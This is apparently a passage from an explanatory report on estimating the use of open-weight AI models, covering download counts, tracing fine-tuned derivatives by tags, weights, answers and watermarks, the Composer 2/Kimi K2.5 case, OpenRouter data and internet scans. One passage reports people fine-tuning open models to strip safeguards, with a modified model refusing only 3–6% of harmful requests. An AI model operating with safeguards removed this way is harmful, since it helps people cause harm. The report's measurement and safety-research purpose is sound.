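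Lambert and Brand argue that the imperfections in download counts matter little for the overall picture, because other data show the same trends. They are right about the shift from American to Chinese models, which also appears in requests sent through OpenRouter. The two sources agree less about individual developers. DeepSeek and Xiaomi led on OpenRouter in January 2026, whereas Qwen was far ahead in downloads. OpenRouter's customers are also a particular group, so this difference doesn't show that the download ranking is wrong, but it is a reason not to rank developers by use based on downloads alone.

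No comparison of this kind gives a number of users. To get from downloads to people, one would need two more quantities:

people served = (downloads ÷ average fetches per deployment) × average people served per deployment

A deployment here means one organisation or person running the model, even if only as a test system. Deployments can differ as much as the test system and the hospital do, so the averages could be almost anything, and the download total doesn't help to estimate either one. The same problem prevents an estimate of the number of applications, since the number of products could vary from ten for a single download to none for ten thousand.

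### Google's billion downloads

On August 20, 2026, Farabet and Lacombe (2026) of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Google's Gemma models had passed a billion downloads. Google did not say which platforms it had counted, whether the total included repeat downloads or how it was divided among models and years. Google engineer Gus Martins added that the figure "doesn't count Android and Chrome integrations", so it excludes copies of Gemma that reach people as part of Google's phone software or browser.

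The announcement is good evidence that many people and machines have downloaded Gemma. It is also reasonable evidence of growth from the 150 million downloads Google had announced in 2025, if Google counted the same way both times.

The download total can't show how many people use Gemma. If each deployment fetched the model ten times on average and served one person, a billion downloads would mean 100 million people. With a thousand fetches per deployment, which the test system in the example reaches in two days, it would mean one million. If each of those deployments served a thousand people, it would mean a billion. Google published nothing that makes one of these figures more likely than the others. Repeated downloads make the total overstate the number of users and missing integrations make it understate that number, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

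Farabet and Lacombe write that the download count matters much less than what people build. In one of their examples, India's National Health Authority uses Gemma 4 in Aarogya Setu 2.0, an app that turns medical reports into standard digital records. The authority may have needed only a few downloads of Gemma to build the app, but the app has over 100 million downloads on Android.

Google put this example under a heading about empowering 100 million citizens, which claims more than the evidence supports. Google's *Bringing AI to India's digital health infrastructure* (2026) explains that the app dates from the COVID-19 pandemic and that the version with Gemma appeared only on June 29, 2026. Many of the 100 million downloads may therefore be years older than the integration, and some of the people who downloaded the app will have deleted it or never used it for a medical report. The health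 authority could probably count the reports that Gemma has processed, and that count would measure Gemma's use in India better than either download total.

Google could make its claim much more informative without collecting new data. It could name the platforms and dates, separate the official models from other people's variants, and state whether repeat downloads count. If it has bought Hugging Face's request logs, it could also publish the number of distinct accounts and IP addresses behind the downloads there. Those figures would show whether the billion downloads came mostly from many downloaders or from a few machines downloading repeatedly, though they would not give the number of users.

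## Tracing fine-tuned and altered versions

Heron's download count doesn't include the altered versions that other people publish. To find out how many exist and what people have changed, its developer can search a hub's records, compare weights, study a product's answers, or check for a mark that it hid in Heron before release. Which of these methods will work depends mostly on how much access the developer has to the suspected derivative.

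### What uploaders declare

When people upload a model to Hugging Face, they can name the base model they made it from. Hugging Face stores the name as a tag, along with whether the new model is a fine-tune, a merge, a compressed copy or an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that works only with the base model. Anyone can collect these tags and build a family tree by linking each model to its declared parent.

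Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, built family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives, but only 18 came directly from IBM's model. Five of those were fine-tunes and 13 were compressed copies. The other 128 all descended from two of the fine-tunes, so IBM would have missed almost nine-tenths of the derivatives if it had counted only the direct ones. Some chains elsewhere on Hugging Face were nearly 40 generations long.

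The model with the most derivatives isn't necessarily the most downloaded. In the same data, Black Forest Labs' image generator FLUX.1 [dev] had the most direct derivatives, while the most-downloaded model was a detector of explicit images. This is probably because people want to adapt an image generator to their own subjects and styles but can use a detector as it is.

The tags also give clues to what people wanted from a derivative. When Laufer and colleagues compared models with their parents, the labelled task, such as text generation or classification, differed in 23% of pairs. Derivatives usually listed fewer languages than their parents, and the changes strongly favoured English. The licence differed in 15% of about 320,000 pairs, mostly becoming more permissive. If 40 of Heron's derivatives list only Portuguese, its developer learns that some people wanted a Portuguese version and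 can ask their publishers why.

Model cards get less informative further down the tree. Nearly all models with declared relatives had a card, but a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives had a card containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", so software probably wrote at least part of the text.

The trees' main weakness is that they contain only the links that uploaders declared. If a stranger re-uploads Heron as "GreyBird" without naming a base model, and 50 people then fine-tune GreyBird and declare it as their base model, all 51 models sit in a separate tree with GreyBird at the root. Missing links add up over generations, so if nine in ten publishers declare their base model, only 73% of the models three steps from Heron have an unbroken chain back to it. In their study of licences, Xu and colleagues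 recovered some undeclared links from names and descriptions, but this method fails when a publisher replaces both.

It can also be unclear where a family begins. Laufer and colleagues treat two sizes of Qwen1.5 as unrelated because Alibaba published each as a separate base model. Anyone counting all of Qwen's derivatives has to decide which family trees to add together.

### Comparing weights

If GreyBird's publisher has put the weights on a hub, Heron's developer can download them and compare them with its own. A new model's weights normally start as random numbers, which training then adjusts. The model's computing units are arranged in layers, often thousands to a layer, and their order within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping unit 17 with unit 4,000, along with their connections, would not change the model's answers. There is therefore no reason to expect two models that started from different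 random numbers to have similar units in the same positions, even if they were trained on the same text. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights and usually changes them only a little, so its unit 17 still resembles its parent's unit 17.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, which Casper and colleagues discuss in their review of open problems. The test measures how similar two models are, then repeatedly shuffles the order of the units in one of them and measures again. If the models are unrelated, the real order should match no better than a shuffled one. With 999 shuffles, the real order would score highest by chance only once in 1,000 tests. The probability of getting a match at least this strong between unrelated models is called a p-value.

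Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. That is a very good result, but a model hub contains far more pairs. A method that errs in 1% of cases would still make no mistakes in 210 comparisons about one time in eight. The p-values are more reassuring than the perfect score, because a cautious user can require a much smaller p-value before declaring a match.

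A match shows that two models share an origin, but not that one descends from the other. If Heron's developer had itself started from Qwen, every other fine-tune of Qwen would match Heron too, including those not derived from Heron. Release dates can rule out some candidates, since a model published before Heron can't descend from it. Researchers have also reconstructed whole family trees of models from weights alone, though Casper and colleagues consider this impractical for an entire hub. It would take millions of comparisons, and people may upload thousands of new models a day. Heron's developer has an easier task, because it needs to compare each candidate only with Heron.

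Casper and colleagues describe several cases that existing tracing methods handle badly. Most methods assume that a model has one parent, so they struggle with merged models, and none can accurately measure how much each parent contributed. They also struggle with distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. The new model can gain much of the old one's ability without inheriting any of its weights. The methods would also need to be more robust to deal with people who want to hide a model's origin.

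### Testing answers only

Many derivatives exist only inside hosted products whose weights can't be inspected from outside. Outsiders can still send prompts and study the answers for a fingerprint, a trait the model happens to have that helps identify it.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares models' answers in this way. Its test gives the same prompts to the suspected derivative, the suspected base model and a set of unrelated control models. It counts how often the suspected derivative produces the same next token as each of the other models. The test reports a match if the suspected derivative agrees with the suspected base model significantly more often than with any of the controls.

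Suppose a tax assistant agrees with Heron on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480. The choice of prompts would typically shift this gap of 14 percentage points by only about two points, so chance is a poor explanation. The assistant may well descend from Heron, unless the two resemble each other for some other reason that doesn't apply to the controls.

Nikolić and colleagues ran the test, which does not use the models' weights, on two collections with more than 600 models in total. Between 90% and 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test identified 80% to 90% of the true derivatives.

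Commercial products are likely to be harder to trace. A company may add hidden instructions to each prompt, filter the answers or divide requests among several models, and any of these could make a derivative look less like its parent. The models in the experiment were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which companies have used as a base for products, has a trillion.

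Distillation can cause the opposite error by making unrelated models look related. In an April 2026 letter, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China repeated American developers' accusation that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with American models for distillation. If the accusation is true, a test that compares models' answers could link a Chinese model to an American one even though the two share no weights. That link would be a false match in a count of derivatives, but it could be a useful lead in an investigation of distillation.

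### Watermarks

Before publishing Heron, its developer could add a watermark, a feature meant to identify the model later. For some watermarks, the program that runs the model influences its choice of words to create a pattern in the text. These work well on a developer's own servers but are much less useful for open weights, because users choose which program to run.

Other watermarks are part of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe faint patterns spread across the weights, which a developer can check for only if it has the weights of the suspected derivative. They also describe unusual behaviours that a developer trains into the model and can later check for through an ordinary chat window.

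Suppose Heron's developer trains the model to give a specific answer to each of five nonsense phrases, and declares a match if another model gives at least three of those answers. If an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each answer, and the five results are independent, it will pass about once in 100,000 tries. If later training weakens the watermark so that a derivative of Heron has only a 70% chance of giving each answer, the derivative will still pass 84% of the time.

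Those figures are probably too optimistic, because the results are unlikely to be independent. Training that makes a model forget one phrase may well make it forget all five. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which watermarks for attributing content became undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning, compression and merging. They add that the field has no standard way to measure how well watermarks survive realistic combinations of changes. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a model is unrelated to Heron.

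A watermark also sends nothing back to the developer, so someone has to suspect that a product uses the model, get access to it and try the watermark's trigger phrases. To convince anyone else of a match, the developer has to reveal at least some of the phrases, which others could then imitate or train a model to avoid.

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports of 16 well-known open-weight models or families, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and FLUX, and found no mention of watermarks or any other way of tracing derivatives. The developers may have used watermarks without saying so, since secrecy makes a watermark more useful, but outsiders can't count on one to trace these models.

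Cryptography may eventually let publishers prove how they trained a model. Casper and colleagues consider this too expensive for large models at present. It would also work only if whoever made the derivative cooperated.

### False alarms in a large search

A test that works well on one suspected derivative can flag mostly unrelated models when run on a whole hub. Suppose Heron's developer tests 100,000 models, of which 1,000 descend from Heron. If the test finds 95% of the descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the other models, it flags 950 descendants and 990 models that don't descend from Heron.

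| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants of Heron | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other models | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,940 | 98,060 | 100,000 |

A test might detect 95% of a model's descendants and wrongly match 1% of unrelated models. A developer that ran it on 100,000 models, including 1,000 descendants, would get 1,940 matches, and 51% of them would be false. Unrelated models outnumber descendants by 99 to one in this example, so even a small error rate produces many false matches. If the developer ran the same test on 1,000 models, half of them descendants, it would get 475 correct matches and five false ones, so 99% of its matches would be correct.

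Nikolić and colleagues report that 90% to 95% of their matches were correct, but that rate can't be assumed to hold on a hub. It depends on how common derivatives are among the models tested, and true derivatives of any one model are rare among the millions on a hub.

Heron's developer could require stronger evidence for each match. If it still found the same 950 true matches, it could have at most 50 false ones for 95% of its matches to be correct. That would require an error rate of about 0.05% on unrelated models, a twentieth of the original rate. The stricter standard would probably miss some true descendants.

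It could also run a different test on the 1,940 flagged models. If this test had the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the original test's, about 903 true matches and 10 false ones would remain. In practice the mistakes may overlap, because a model trained on much the same text as Heron could falsely match on two different tests of its answers. Comparing weights would be a better check on a test of answers than running another test of answers.

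The total can be useful even when the individual matches are unreliable. If *F* is the number of flagged models among *N*, *r* is the share of descendants that the test finds and *e* is the share of unrelated models that it wrongly flags, the estimated number of descendants is (*F* − *eN*)/(*r* − *e*). Here that gives (1,940 − 1,000)/0.94, or 1,000, which is the true number. But the estimate depends on accurate error rates. If the test flags 1.5% of unrelated models rather than 1%, the same 1,940 matches imply only about 470 descendants. A developer would therefore need to measure the error rate on the kinds of models that it searches, and report the estimate as a range.

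A developer needs stronger evidence to accuse someone publicly than to publish an estimate. Heron's developer could reasonably report "roughly 1,000 derivatives" from such a search, but if it wrote to all 1,940 publishers to complain about missing credit, most of the letters would go to people who had never used Heron.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The best-known discovery of an undisclosed base model did not rely on statistics. On March 19, 2026, Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2. According to the committees' letter, Anysphere said it had continued training a base model but did not name it.

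A developer who goes by Fynn found the name within hours. VentureBeat reports that Fynn used a program on their own machine to record the requests Cursor sent to its servers, and one request contained the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January, and "rl" is a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its output. Cursor had blocked this kind of recording for its previous model, and it soon did the same for Composer 2.

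Moonshot's employees apparently ran their own test of Composer 2's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. besthub.dev's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that they found it identical to Kimi's. That would be weaker evidence than the identifier, because a company can reuse another's tokenizer without using its weights.

Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, an article on a personal website, describes how the admission came in stages. Lee Robinson of Cursor at first wrote only that the model had "started from an open-source base". He said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Nobody can divide up a model's ability this way, so the figure doesn't show how much of Composer 2's ability comes from Kimi. Aman Sanger, a co-founder,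 called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base".

Moonshot said publicly that it was proud Kimi had provided the foundation. It added that Cursor had access to Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence allows commercial use but requires large commercial products to display the name "Kimi K2.5" prominently in their user interface. besthub.dev gives the thresholds as 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue, which appears to be a monthly figure. Cursor's $29.3 billion valuation, which besthub.dev cites as proof that Cursor was over the limit, doesn't show how much revenue it had. But Cursor had more than a million daily users, according to the committees' letter, so an average of $20 a month from each would have put it over the revenue threshold. It probably passed that threshold, and its interface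 mentioned only Composer 2. If so, Cursor was breaking the display requirement unless its arrangement with Fireworks had replaced that requirement. Moonshot said the partnership was authorised but didn't disclose the terms, so it's unclear whether the requirement still applied.

It is also unclear what Moonshot knew before the launch. A blog post, *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, reports that several Moonshot employees posted that Cursor had not asked them for a licence, and that the posts then disappeared. Those employees evidently didn't know about the arrangement with Fireworks. Colleagues who dealt with Fireworks might have known, or Fireworks might have had permission to serve customers without naming them to Moonshot. In April the committees asked Anysphere for its communications with Moonshot and Fireworks about licensing, hosting and commercial terms. Those communications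 would probably show what Moonshot knew.

If Moonshot didn't know, it had missed one of the most prominent uses of its model, even though a business partner had arranged the access. A clause requiring Fireworks to report its largest customers would have solved the problem. The methods for tracing derivatives would have worked less well, because Composer 2 had no page on a hub and no public weights, and its extensive further training would have made it harder to identify the base model from its answers. Fynn succeeded because Cursor had left a revealing name in its traffic, so the case provides little evidence of how many other companies have built products on undisclosed base models.

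Even a confirmed finding about which model a product is built on can go out of date. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that Cursor might drop Chinese models altogether.

### What a derivative's page can show

A derivative's public page is usually good evidence of what its publisher intended. If someone publishes "HeronMed" and describes it as "medical" on its card, that shows the publisher had medicine in mind, but not that a clinic uses the model. The publisher may be a student who made it for a course, and the people who downloaded it may be other students. Publishers can also state a purpose that no developer would want, such as imitating a particular real person.

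Tracing can also reveal weakened safeguards. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The publisher of a modified model may advertise this, and a tester can measure it by sending the same harmful requests to the modified model and its base model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) refused roughly 95% of harmful requests, while a modified version refused between 3% and 6%.

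A low refusal rate does not prove bad intent or harm. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. Testing every derivative is a large job, and Casper and colleagues report that hubs already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

| Finding about a derivative | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
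| The uploader names Heron as the base model | Probable descent from Heron | Whether the uploader is right |
| The weights match Heron's | A common origin | Which model came first, and who uses either |
| The card says "medical" | The publisher's stated purpose | Whether any clinic uses it |
| It refuses far fewer harmful requests than Heron | Weakened safeguards | Whether anyone weakened them deliberately or has misused it |
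| It has 50,000 downloads and 30 derivatives of its own | Public interest | The number of users, and what happened to them |

### Private derivatives

Companies do not have to publish the models they fine-tune for themselves, and those models may get far more use than most public ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China investigated three such companies and published a joint report in November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of part of the report, Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. Each day, one assistant handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts, and a fine-tuned model summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls.

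These models won't appear in Qwen's family tree unless Airbnb publishes them. Airbnb runs them on American service providers' infrastructure, so its requests don't go to Alibaba's servers. The committees say that Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba might have had no record of this use beyond a few downloads among hundreds of millions.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had authorised 25 families of Chinese models and deployed them in a "non-trivial" way, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing and serving. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers.

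Public discussion reveals little about private derivatives. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 discussion threads about 38 models on Hugging Face for *When Models Meet Users* and found that talk of fine-tuning concentrated on the smaller models. People may fine-tune large models less often because it requires expensive hardware. But a company that can afford the hardware probably also has engineers who don't need to ask for help publicly, and it may not want competitors to know what it is building.

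The committees found out about Airbnb and DoorDash by asking. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that both companies and Anysphere briefed the lawmakers on how they had integrated the models. A developer can ask too, but a company is more likely to answer two congressional committees than a supplier it has never paid. The committees were also particularly interested in Chinese models and described their three cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive", so their findings can't show how common private derivatives are across the economy.

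One of the committees' recommendations is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product. If Anysphere had published one for Composer 2, nobody would have needed to intercept its traffic. The list would show a model's ancestry even when the weights are private, but only if companies filled it in honestly. It would not show how the product is used. If Airbnb listed Qwen as the base of its assistant, Alibaba would still not know which countries the guests were writing from or whether the answers had helped them.

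## Estimating countries and sectors of use

Developers and researchers have to estimate where an open-weight model's users are, and what kind of organisation they work for, from records that other people keep for their own purposes. Each record covers a different group of users, and none covers all of them.

### Requests sent through OpenRouter

OpenRouter keeps records of its customers' requests to both open and closed models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from the year to November 2025. The data included the model, time and number of tokens for each request, but not the text. By the end of the period, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens.

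OpenRouter's *State of AI* assigns each request to the country where the customer's account is billed. In the web version of the study, the United States has the largest share of tokens at 47.17%, followed by Singapore at 9.21%, Germany at 7.51% and China at 6.01%.

Singapore's share of OpenRouter's tokens is suspiciously high for a country of about six million people. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that 61% of working-age people in Singapore used AI in late 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. Even at that rate, Singapore would have had only about 2% of the tokens if tokens were proportional to users. Companies that operate across Asia probably pay from Singapore, and Aubakirova and colleagues warn that one billing address can cover staff in several regions.

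The tables are also slightly inconsistent. The United States and Canada together account for 49.07% of tokens, but North America as a whole has only 47.22%. The two tables may cover different periods. Both tables also combine open and closed models, so they don't show where people use Llama or DeepSeek, which is a bigger problem for an open-weight developer. OpenRouter could publish a country table for each model from the same records.

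The study has data on tasks but not on industries. OpenRouter's software labels about 0.25% of prompts and responses, taken from customers who agreed to this in return for a discount. A Google classifier assigns each prompt a topic based on up to its first 1,000 characters. By this method, roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens handled by open-weight models, and programming 15% to 20%. A hospital engineer who asks for help with a database would count under programming, so the labels can't show how much use comes from hospitals. Customers with confidential data are also less likely to accept the discount.

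Counting tokens gives extra weight to tasks with long prompts. Programming prompts often exceed 20,000 tokens, so one of them can count as much as 100 questions of 200 tokens each. A single customer can also shift the totals. OpenRouter attributes a May 2025 jump in one of its charts largely to one large account.

The average for open-weight models is a poor predictor of how any one of them is used. Roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's tokens, while programming made up 40% to 60% of Qwen's. Heron's developer would have no reason to expect either pattern.

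OpenRouter's data is less representative than Aubakirova and colleagues claim. They acknowledge that it largely leaves out company use and locally run models. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter in their study of downloads because its users and selection of models are limited and its figures are skewed towards models that have no API elsewhere.

Models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share on OpenRouter, a finding Mozilla.ai questioned in *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*. Aubakirova and colleagues accept that small models are the ones people most often run on their own machines, so total use of small models may have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell.

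Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* reports that open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens that could be classed as open or closed in a later snapshot of OpenRouter. This is good evidence that OpenRouter's customers have moved towards open models, but weak evidence about the wider population, most of whom use ChatGPT or a similar app and never use OpenRouter.

### Scanning the internet for exposed servers

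Some self-hosted models can be detected over the internet. Ollama, a program for running models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Anyone can then find the machine by trying IP addresses and retrieve a list of the models Ollama has.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, counted exposed machines over 293 days with Censys, which maps devices on the internet. *Silent Brothers* (SentinelLABS, January 2026) reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries. According to The Hacker News (2026), China had a little over 30%. The other leading countries were the United States, Germany, France, South Korea, India, Russia, Singapore, Brazil and the United Kingdom.

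A scan locates the machine, which may be far from the people who use it. Virginia had 18% of the American machines but has less than 3% of the country's population. SentinelLABS attributes this to the state's many data centres.

Sectors are harder to estimate than countries because an internet address usually reveals the company that provides the connection, not the customer behind it. SentinelLABS classified machines by type of network, which would not identify a customer such as a clinic. It could not determine the type for 16% to 19% of machines, depending on the method. One of its classifications puts 56% of machines on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers, while another puts 32% in a telecom and residential group.

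The total of 175,108 also overstates how many machines were running steadily. SentinelLABS saw 36% of them only once, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Home internet providers often change their customers' addresses, so the scan may have counted some machines more than once.

The scan's main bias is that it finds only servers left open to the internet. It would miss a hospital with competent security staff and anyone who kept Ollama's default setting. China's large share might mean that more people there run models themselves, or that more of them change the setting. Nobody knows what fraction of machines are exposed. If 10% are, the scan implies a total of about 1.75 million machines, and if 1% are, about 17.5 million.

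Scans do give some information about which models people install. SentinelLABS found the same three leading families whether it counted machines, observations or days. They are not the same leaders as in other data:

| Evidence | What it counts | Leading open-weight families |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads to March 2026 | Requests for files | Qwen, then Llama |
| OpenRouter, November 2024 to November 2025 | Tokens | DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama |
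| SentinelLABS scan | Exposed machines with the model installed | Llama, Qwen2, Gemma2 |

Size probably explains much of the difference. DeepSeek's main models are far too large for a home computer, so people send requests to a hosting service. The most common size on the exposed machines was 8 to 14 billion parameters, which suits Google's Gemma. Google would underestimate Gemma's use if it relied on OpenRouter, where its open models came tenth, and DeepSeek would underestimate the use of its own models if it relied on the scan. DeepSeek has also published small models made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama, and a scan that sorts models by architecture may count these as Qwen or Llama.

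### Does Microsoft's map show DeepSeek's app or its weights?

A map in Microsoft's report on late 2025 shows DeepSeek's "market share" as 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) adds figures of around 25% for Iran and 23% for Syria.

These are almost certainly shares for DeepSeek's chatbot. Microsoft does not define "market share" in the report, but for how it measures AI use, it refers readers to *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025). That paper uses data from Windows computers on visits to 19 AI sites and apps, including DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini, and adjusts for people without a computer and for use on phones.

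This method would miss a company in Minsk that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server, because the company never visits DeepSeek's site. It would also count a student who uses the free chatbot but has never downloaded a model. Microsoft credits DeepSeek's spread partly to its open licence, but this kind of data can't separate the effect of the licence from that of a free app. ClickOrlando reports that DeepSeek's share was often high where it was the default chatbot on phones from companies such as Huawei, which suggests that the app explains some of the spread.

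The highest figures are among the least certain, even as estimates for the chatbot. Misra and colleagues warn that their data are limited in Russia and Iran, and partly in China. They mix a country's result with the world average where unusually few people share data with Microsoft. Suppose 10% of the observed users in a country use AI, the world average is 15%, and people there share data at half the average rate. The two figures then get equal weight, so the estimate is 12.5%. Microsoft does not explain whether it adjusted DeepSeek's shares in the same way.

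The figure for China also leaves out Doubao, a ByteDance chatbot with a reported 100 million or more daily users. AIport's *AI Diffusion or AI Visibility* points out that Microsoft's data miss it, and it is not among the 19 services in the 2025 paper. If Doubao had as many users as all the listed services in China combined, and none of its users used the others, DeepSeek's share would fall from 89% to about 45%.

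A model can also have a large share of a country's AI users but reach only a small share of its population. Misra and colleagues estimated that 7.6% of working-age people in Belarus used AI. If 56% of those users used DeepSeek, they would make up about 4% of working-age people.

Microsoft has since updated its estimates of overall AI use. *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter, and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports 18.8% for the second. These totals combine open and closed models, so they don't show where people use downloaded weights.

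### Business surveys and spending records

A survey can reach a company that runs a model on its own machines, because it only needs someone there to answer. But most large surveys don't include questions about particular models. Misra and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 78% of companies used AI in at least one part of the business. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses about AI and publishes results by sector and state. Meta couldn't use either survey to find out how many of those businesses use Llama.

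Adding a question about models would help, but many respondents wouldn't know the answer. For example, a manager whose programmers used Composer 2 at launch would have had no reason to know it was built on Kimi.

Estimating the use of a model that few companies use also requires a very large survey. If 1% of companies use Heron, a survey of 1,000 companies will find about ten users, though the count could easily be five or 15 by chance. Ten is far too few to estimate use by sector. Surveying people who registered to download the model would find more users for the same money, but it would miss users who hadn't registered.

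Spending records avoid the problem of poor memory. *More US firms turn to China's DeepSeek over pricey Silicon Valley AI* (Shen, 2026) reported in June that DeepSeek had topped the "trending" list in a tracker of US companies' spending. A trending list ranks growth, so a small supplier can come first. More importantly, a company that downloads DeepSeek's weights pays DeepSeek nothing. If it rents machines to run them, the bill comes from a cloud provider and probably doesn't name the model.

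Governments publish many of their procurement contracts. These can show that a ministry bought a service built on Llama, which identifies the country and sector with near certainty. But as IBM told the Transparency Index, a government can use open weights without a contract, so procurement records miss some government use. Contracts also don't show how much an agency used what it agreed to buy.

### Llama and the Chinese military

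Published research can reveal a use that no host, hub or survey would find. In November 2024, Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, based mainly on a paper from that June. The paper describes ChatBIT, an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters that six researchers fine-tuned to gather and process intelligence and to help with operational decisions. The researchers came from three Chinese institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

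Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta also argued that one outdated version of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. The researchers had used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that they could achieve much with so little data.

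Meta's reply is reasonable about how much ChatBIT mattered, but Meta doesn't dispute that Llama was used. The paper is strong evidence that researchers at military institutions adapted Llama for military work. Their affiliations establish the country and sector far better than a billing address or an IP address could. The paper doesn't show that any military unit used ChatBIT, and Reuters could not confirm what the model could do.

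The case also doesn't help estimate how common military use is, because an army that relies on a model has good reason to keep quiet about it, while researchers need to publish. Searching papers for the word "Llama" would find many universities and hardly any law firms. It would also detect use long after it began. Five months passed between this paper and the Reuters story, and the work itself was older. In a usage report, Meta could list "adaptation by Chinese military researchers" as observed and "share of use that is military" as unknown.

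Days after the story, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US agencies and contractors working on national security. Meta could ask these military users directly how they used Llama, which it could not realistically do with the PLA.

### What a partial record allows

Suppose that someone does have good figures for part of a model's use. How much do they reveal about the rest?

Let *s* be the observed share, the fraction of all use that the records cover, and let *p* be the fraction of the observed use that falls in one sector, such as health care. Let *u* be the fraction of the unobserved use that falls in that sector. The sector's true share is then

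*T* = *sp* + (1 − *s*)*u*

Nobody knows *u*, but it must lie between 0 and 1. The true share, *T*, therefore lies between *sp*, if none of the unobserved use is in health care, and *sp* + (1 − *s*), if all of it is. Economists call this approach partial identification, and Charles Manski did much to develop it.

With *p* at 30%, the range depends on the observed share as follows:

| Observed share *s* | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
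|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 96.5% |
| 20% | 6% | 86% |
| 50% | 15% | 65% |
| 80% | 24% | 44% |

The distance between the two limits is always 1 − *s*, so collecting more data from the same host doesn't narrow it. If a channel carries 20% of use, the range is 80 percentage points wide whether the sample has a million requests or a billion, provided that a million is enough to estimate *p* accurately. The range also depends on the records putting each request in the right sector, which the OpenRouter labels were not designed to do.

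For open weights, *s* itself is unknown. The range widens as *s* falls, so a developer has to calculate it from the lowest plausible value of *s*. If Heron's developer thinks its records cover between 20% and 50% of use, the range for health care is 6% to 86%. If it can't rule out a value near zero, the range is close to 0% to 100%, and the developer can learn almost nothing about the true share from the records alone.

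The same formula applies to countries. If OpenRouter carried a hypothetical 5% of all requests to AI models, its figure of 47% for the United States would be compatible with a true American share of anywhere from 2% to 97%.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

When *s* is 20% and *p* is 30%, the range is 6% to 86%. Few people would believe either extreme is likely, but ruling them out requires an assumption about the unobserved use.

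The strongest assumption is that unobserved use matches observed use. This reduces the range to a single figure, 30%. People make this assumption, often without noticing, when they quote a host's percentages as if they applied to a whole model. It is hard to defend for health care, because hospitals often choose open weights to keep patients' data away from hosts.

That fact about hospitals supports a weaker assumption, that health care's share of unobserved use is at least as large as its share of observed use. This raises the lower limit, making the range 30% to 86%. The assumption doesn't require any particular figure for the unobserved use.

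A developer might also use other evidence to set limits on *u*. If a good survey of organisations that run Heron themselves suggested that between 15% and 60% of their use was in health care, the true share would lie between 18% and 54%.

Alternatively, the developer can try to raise *s*. Suppose a second host, which handles another 30% of use, reports that half of its requests come from health care. The records now cover 50% of use, and the range narrows to 21–71%. This calculation holds only if the two records don't overlap. A request that OpenRouter passes to a host such as Fireworks could appear in both companies' figures.

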